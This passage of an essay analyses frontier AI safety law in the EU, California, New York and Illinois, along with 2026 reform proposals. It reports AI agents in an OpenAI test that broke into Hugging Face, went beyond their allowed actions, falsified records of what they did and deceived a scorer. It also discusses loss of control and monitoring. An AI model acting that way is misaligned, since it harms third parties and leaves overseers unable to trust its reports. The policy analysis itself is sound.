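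The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) gives the same date and amounts.

### California, New York and Illinois

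California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

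SB 53 makes voluntary safety frameworks enforceable by letting the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own. Smaller developers must also report incidents and publish some basic information, but the act's penalties apply only to large ones. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and few sales could therefore ignore these duties without risking a fine under the act.

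An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has no such rule. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits.

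The act goes further than California's in other respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting rules. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mostly identifies the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the office does not have to approve the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

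Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law follows the same template as California's and New York's, but it also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither of those states does (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California and New York, a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a "self-described policy commitment".

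The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted report, and the act entitles state officials only to that version. The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the act requires, including following its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could pass.

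| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California |
| Threshold for a model | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
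| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure | As in New York, plus an annual audit; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who checks | European Commission | Attorney general; emergency services office reviews incidents | Attorney general and a new state office | Independent auditor, attorney general and emergency management agency |
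| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Can an authority stop a model? | Yes, on the EU market | Not under this act | Not under this act | Not under this act |

California added two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires labs to hire an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that by January 2028 a state agency must begin setting up a system to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

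The companion law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public register by January 2029, after which auditors must register to sell the audits the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and they can lose their registration if they break the rules. If Congress or another state later requires audits, California may have the beginnings of an auditing profession to carry them out.

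### What the executive order leaves voluntary

President Trump also issued an executive order on frontier AI in 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. President Biden's order of October 2023, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act to require developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No federal statute requires a lab to submit a frontier model for testing before release, so submission remains voluntary under the 2026 order. Delaying a release and acting on what government testers find are also voluntary.

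### Training and internal deployment

The EU's rules depend on whether a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to address risks from development. The most likely reading is that a company must address those risks for a model it later sells, but not for one it never offers to anyone.

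The act probably did not cover the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A lab could keep its most dangerous model for its own research indefinitely and remain largely outside the European rules, although some of its staff would consider that safer than releasing it.

The state laws cover more of what happens inside the labs. They define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model, and the framework must address the possibility that a model used internally gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential, and none of the three laws lets an official end a training run because of what a summary contains.

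These laws mostly don't cover military use, since the EU exempts exclusively military systems and the states exclude lawful federal activity. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a clause in a Pentagon contract could override a duty under the California law.

### Whether the July attack would count

All three states' laws list a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The laws therefore cover loss of control mainly on the basis of the damage it could do, and a company has to judge whether a minor loss of control is a sign of a major one.

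SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The Hugging Face attack would not have qualified as a catastrophe that had already happened or as a loss of control that caused death or injury. It could have qualified only if a model deceived its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, and did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

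A prosecutor could argue that the attack met this definition because some agents falsified parts of the record of their actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was minor and that most of the deception was aimed at Hugging Face or an imagined scorer. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about this, which is a weakness in a rule meant to get information to the state quickly.

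California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after learning enough to believe that one has occurred. In July, OpenAI went eleven days without noticing what its agents were doing, and a shorter deadline would not have helped during that time. None of the three states sets a standard for how well developers must monitor their models, so a company that watches its models less closely may have less to report.

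### Publishing a policy and proving safety

The state laws require developers to publish a policy and follow it, but set no minimum level of safety. This leaves developers free to drop commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its pledge to pause. California's SB 53 was already in force, and it allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state could have punished Anthropic for breaking the old pledge, but SB 53 did not prevent the company from withdrawing it.

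Enforceable frameworks may also make companies more cautious about what they promise. A breach is easy to identify when a lab has committed to stopping training at a precise test score, so the lab may instead promise "appropriate mitigations", which would let it defend almost any decision. However, the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and journalists, investors and staff can compare a published framework with the company's conduct.

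Legislators had a good reason to start with disclosure. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, and a standard written in 2025 might have required the wrong tests by 2026. The EU's code comes closer to requiring proof, because a company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. But it can release the model without waiting for the Commission to agree.

### Whether the penalties deter

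Suppose the lab in the earlier example, which expects to gain $1.5 billion from a release that would leave society worse off, has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion. If the release breaks European law, the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion. Even if the lab were certain to be caught and fined the maximum, it would still have a net gain of $0.3 billion. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected fine falls to $0.6 billion and the expected net gain rises to $0.9 billion. The fine would have to be $3 billion, or 7.5 percent of turnover, to cancel the gain at those odds.

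The Commission's power to withdraw a model makes the European rules a stronger deterrent than the fine alone. If a quarter of the lab's $2 billion in earnings from the model came from the EU, losing that market would cost the lab another $0.5 billion. The total loss of $1.7 billion would then exceed the gain, but only if the Commission was certain to act before the lab earned the money. If the chance of that were 50 percent, the expected loss would be $0.85 billion and the release would again be profitable.

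The state penalties hardly affect this calculation. A lab with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover a $1 million penalty in about 13 minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.2 percent of the lab's gain from the release. At a 50 percent chance of detection, California would need to prove 3,000 violations to make the release unprofitable. The release itself would not be a violation, because the state laws do not prohibit labs from releasing dangerous models.

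The same penalties may be large enough to make labs do the paperwork. If a risk report costs $200,000 to prepare and a lab without one has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, so writing the report is cheaper. The penalty fails to deter lying when the truth would delay a profitable model, because the lab then weighs the fine against its earnings from the model. These figures leave out lawsuits and bad publicity, which companies also want to avoid.

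### Enforcement so far

The Commission has issued its first binding requests for information. It can use them to examine a company's records, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives false answers, but a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation. No authority appears to have fined a frontier lab under any of the four laws by the start of December 2026. At that point the Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect.

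In the United States, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a lab that misled customers about its safeguards. It usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of that ban, but it can obtain an order telling the company what to change and seek penalties if the company violates the order. Its conclusions about the labs are not yet known.

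California's lawsuit against OpenAI is also at an early stage. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so if a court found one violation in each of the 80 or more alleged losses of control, the maximum total would be at least $80 million. That would still be small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well SB 53 works from day to day, because incident reports are exempt from public records law. California will publish anonymised summaries of them from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The July 2026 attack partly supports this objection, since Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents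 were responsible.

### What liability law adds

People who suffer harm can also sue under ordinary law. The new statutes preserve that right, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows for New York. The New York and Illinois statutes create no new right to sue, however. Damages have no fixed cap like the one on statutory penalties, so liability could in principle make a lab pay for much more of the harm it causes.

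In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the lab owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, a test associated with Judge Learned Hand. A lab that refused to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would have prevented $5 billion in expected harm would fail this test. But the victim would have to prove those figures, and the lab holds most of the evidence.

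Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence if it sued OpenAI, because OpenAI's own account shows that staff had weeks of warning signs and let the testing continue. Most victims would have no such account. If an agent broke into a hospital through several hijacked computers, the hospital might never find out which lab had trained the model. Even if it did, the lab could argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, or that a customer had given the agent bad instructions. Laws against computer intrusion are also hard to apply, because they generally require a person to have acted intentionally.

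Safety frameworks and audits may help victims who sue a lab by showing what precautions it thought necessary, but they could also help the lab by suggesting that it behaved responsibly. An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, but the final law dropped this. A bill introduced in Illinois would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol.

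Even when damages are unlimited, a lab has less incentive to hold back if cases against it are hard to prove. The lab in the example would hold back only if it expected to pay at least 20 percent of any damage. If victims won only one case in ten but recovered their full losses when they won, the lab would expect to pay 10 percent and would still release.

Product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that the company was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and the victim usually still has to show what was wrong with the design. The EU has gone further with a directive that expressly covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity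 makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI had never put the research model on the market.

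## Proposals for stronger regulation and the objections to them

None of the American state laws lets an official stop a dangerous model, and the EU can withdraw one only from its own market. Most of the major reform proposals of 2026 would let someone block a model earlier. They differ on who should have that power, what they should measure, and what should happen to a lab that fails the assessment.

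### Compulsory testing

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, an outline for federal law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

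Every six months a developer would publish a report on these risks. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about how large the risks are. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
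- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer had fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Only the last ground for action requires a finding that a model is dangerous. The agency could therefore act against a lab that withheld information from its evaluator without proving what the evaluator would have found. But Anthropic presents the power to block as one of several options and says lawmakers could start with a lighter measure. None of the remedies it proposes would stop a training run.

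### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals of 30 November would let regulators step in earlier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, they would apply only to frontier companies and have five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
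2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them, as Anthropic has done voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit.** For 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
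5. **Pacing.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no values.

He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each model needed its predecessor's help and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day rule 26. The wait would therefore restrain a runaway loop much more than today's labs. A lab that takes four months to produce each generation would lose its best model's help for at least half that time, but its researchers could keep using the previous model.

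The rule would also need a definition of "much more capable". If it meant a gain of 10 percent on some scale, a lab could train five models in a row, each 8 percent better than the last, and end up with one 47 percent better than the model it started from, without having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the waiting period.

### OpenAI's shared limits

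Altman and Brockman's memo of the same day proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people." The limits would depend largely on perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty in predicting text, which falls as the model improves. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

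Pachocki argues for this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Under his "common limits", developers would commit not to go below an agreed score until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. OpenAI does not say who would check the scores or what would happen to a lab that went below the limit.

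Perplexity has one advantage over computing power, the measure most of the laws use. It reflects the gains labs keep making by getting more out of the same computers, but it misses other gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same although nearly three years separate them. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason step by step. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress.

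Labs also divide text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict, so two equally good models can get different scores. Microsoft's AI chief objects that the labs' figures are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An outside body could reduce this problem by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. Pachocki admits both weaknesses and wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements. He has good reason to want an early measure, because labs often learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

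### A ban and a global pact

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Congress, rather than an agency, would make the basic decision, but somebody would still have to judge which systems the ban covered. Models already outperform most people at programming and mathematics but do badly at other things, so the judgment would depend on which abilities counted and whether a system had to surpass people at all of them.

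VandeHei and Allen report that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments could agree to that principle quickly because it leaves open the hard questions of how to measure control, who could inspect a lab in another country and what penalty a country would face for breaking the pact.

| Proposal | What somebody measures | Who decides | What follows a failure |
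|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Four catastrophic risks, and the quality of the evaluation | An agency, relying on outside evaluators and perhaps a court | Fines, no new releases, limits on models in use |
| Amodei's November principles | Dangerous capabilities, compared with safeguards | Regulators, with government or licensed testers | No release, training or internal use |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity and other tests, then monitorability | Still open | The lab holds at the limit |
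| Sanders and Casar's bill | Whether AI surpasses human intellect | Congress | A permanent ban |
| The British call for a pact | Whether humans remain in control | Governments | Still open |

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic from competition. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, and added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a lab with $500 million would spend 10 percent.

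Supporters of regulation usually reply that small firms would be exempt. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending would fall far below the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, whatever size of model it trained. This answers most of what Sacks says about custom models. The exemption doesn't help a company that has just crossed the thresholds and hopes to catch up with the leaders, but a legislature could reduce that problem by making the duties grow with a firm's size. A law that ignores smaller models also misses part of the danger, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

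Companies can also capture regulation by making it too light. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that was much weaker than the principles Amodei published six weeks later. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge. The draft would also override some state laws. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all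 of 2025.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft, saying that it translated the June framework and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the threshold came from California law and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face breach would not have reached the threshold. Commerce might have argued that the breach revealed a larger danger to come, but it would have had to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. Mowshowitz does welcome the draft's improvement on earlier bills in allowing a court to halt a lab's internal use of a model.

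Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was harsher after Amodei's essay appeared, praising it but saying that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions" and that the only federal bill it had supported did none of what the essay recommends. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic could address much of the suspicion by publicly supporting a bill containing them.

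### China

American limits would not apply to Chinese labs. Amodei himself, quoted by Freedom Bunker, writes that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a rule delayed American labs by 45 days per model generation, they produced three generations a year and China did not slow down. A six-month lead would disappear in about 16 months. Losing it would be a serious drawback if American voters fear a Chinese government with superior AI more than they fear an accident at home.

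Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in September he also asked for better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Congress may tighten the chip controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia in November led to a bipartisan push for stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

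Export controls can preserve a lead for a while, but they give China no reason to build AI more carefully and may make it less willing to negotiate. An agreement could do more if each side could check that the other was complying. Outsiders could check a cap on computing power by looking for signs of large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. A waiting period before a model can be used to design its successor would be much harder to check, because computers use electricity in much the same way for that work as for answering customers.

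Embedded evaluators could check whether a lab is observing a waiting period, because they can see what its staff and models are working on. Amodei also sees them as a way for American companies to verify one another's promises. Extending the arrangement to China would require each country to admit outsiders to laboratories it regards as vital to its security. So far, the two governments have agreed only to a hotline for AI incidents and further talks.

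Of the five principles, the China objection also applies most strongly to the waiting period and the capability thresholds, because they are meant to cause delay. Risk reports and audits take money and staff but need not delay a model by much.

### Regulators without enough staff or time

In his June essay, Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic decisions well. He adds that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may take to act. A regulator would also have to hire people the labs can pay far more.

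He proposes that private organisations do the testing and that the government authorise and inspect them. These organisations could specialise, hire outside civil service pay scales and grow with demand. But if a lab can choose its evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, with a common industry fund to pay them. Its October draft was less strict and let labs pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, although an evaluator on a fixed fee may still be lenient in the hope of being rehired.

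Aviation, Amodei's preferred model for regulation, shows how delegating safety checks to companies can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet. Their power to do so probably saved lives, but delegation had made it easier to miss the fault that led to the crashes.

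Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that they can be made hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy. An evaluator could catch this by comparing the documents with what staff do, which is the best argument for putting evaluators inside the labs. Evaluators still wouldn't help with dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

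### A government that misuses the power to block

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. After the dispute over military use, the Pentagon already tried to exclude Anthropic from far more than Pentagon contracts. The administration could have made a stronger threat if it had also had the power to block Anthropic's next model.

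Such a threat can work even if the courts would eventually reject it. If a new model would earn a lab $50 million a day and a judge took 40 days to lift an unjustified block, the lab would lose $2 billion and perhaps its place in the market. To avoid that, it might drop a restriction on surveillance that the Pentagon disliked. An official could also overlook a model's faults because the military wanted it soon.

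Anthropic's framework contains three possible protections for labs. The agency might have to go to court instead of imposing penalties itself. It might have to act on one of the four listed grounds rather than on its own view of the risk. And it would have to treat equally capable models alike, with a quick appeal for any lab that thought it had been singled out. The second would protect best against a political vendetta, because officials would need an independent evaluator's finding or a real procedural failure. It would also leave the government unable to act if the evaluator missed a risk.

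Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown has a similar drawback, since agents that are breaking into other companies could continue until the hearing. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue afterwards. The framework allows a compromise in which an emergency order expires after a fixed period unless a court upholds it.

Defenders of a statute can also point out that the government already stops models without one. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz thinks this improvised intervention damaged relations with American allies, and that a formal procedure open to quick challenge would be much better. A law with clear grounds and deadlines may therefore restrain officials more than it empowers them, but only if it also limits their informal methods.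 Anthropic's draft tried to do this by barring every other agency from suspending a model.

### Pacing as too little

Other critics think the proposals would let dangerous work continue. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, says that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today." The design of the waiting period partly supports him, since it limits how often a new model can help with the next one but not how much each model improves. Amodei can reply that his fifth principle deals with the size of each improvement, but whether it does depends on thresholds that he leaves to an agency.

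Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so this approach will fail and companies will "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." If they are right, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's October draft, Commerce would have to show that a model was dangerous, so a lack of good tests would lead to approval. Under OpenAI's memo, labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. If none could, they would all have to stop, so pacing would become a pause.

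Sanders wants to start with the pause. Common Dreams quotes him comparing the labs to a driver heading for a cliff, who needs to brake, not just slow down. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked the court for something similar, including a halt to further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included every country, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

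Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take a position between the two. They think the United States should now prepare the means to slow automated AI research, and choose measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is sensible if the warning signs come early enough for somebody to use those measures. Yoon, Westover and Sheffield are less confident than Fist and Khan that they will.

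### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject it regulates. It can set a ceiling, which voids stricter state rules, or a floor, which leaves them in force. If a federal law gave labs 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would lapse under a ceiling, but labs would still have to meet it under a floor.

The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws was a budget bill that the House passed in 2025. It would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years without setting any federal safety rules in its place. Amodei argued that this would be "the worst of both worlds", with no action by the states and no national policy as a backstop, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic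 lobbied members of Congress against the bill and that this angered White House officials. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to get a similar result by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, says the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI.

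Political and legal pressure can block or weaken state AI laws without a court ruling. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican lawmaker's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original law.

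The case for one national rule is stronger than these episodes suggest. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade group. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports CCIA president Matt Schruers as saying that some state laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so, and that such conflicts hurt small companies most. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a more modest bargain, in which Congress would block certain kinds of state AI law for three years and require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices, while courts kept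 applying ordinary liability law.

Even a three-year preemption of state AI laws is controversial. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed one in a draft covered by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, says "three years is a lifetime in AI." The frontier models of late 2023 could barely act as agents, which supports his point.

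The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed turning this clause into "floor preemption", so that it would override only weaker state laws. Courts would still have to decide which law was weaker, since a state might, for instance, require faster reports than the federal law but for fewer kinds of incident.

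Amodei now takes the same side. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's June framework was slightly more open to preemption, accepting it in narrow areas if Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's own. The October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Cimino said afterwards that Anthropic would revise the wording, and that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law unless it limits regulation elsewhere. Some preemption may therefore be necessary to pass a federal statute. How much is worth accepting depends on what the statute requires, and the Democrats who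 take over Congress in January have less need to accept bad terms, though Trump can still veto a bill.

### The gap on military use

Most of these proposals concern models that escape control or help outsiders do harm, and they barely address what a government may do with a model that works as intended. Anthropic's framework uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes lawful federal activity, so a bill that copied the full definition would exclude most military use too. The national security testing in Amodei's November principles would not determine how the American army may use a model, though it might show that the model could help a foreign army.

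In his June essay, Amodei proposes that fully autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, should have to answer to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. He worries that an automated army would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. But he makes this proposal in a section on civil liberties, and Anthropic's framework for developers contains no such rule.

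A permanent ban on superintelligence would also keep it from armed forces, unless Congress exempted them, but it would not affect the models that already help officers choose targets. The British principle that humans must always control AI could cover those models, but governments would first have to agree on whether an officer who approves a target within a few seconds controls the decision. Governments have already spent years on such questions in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.
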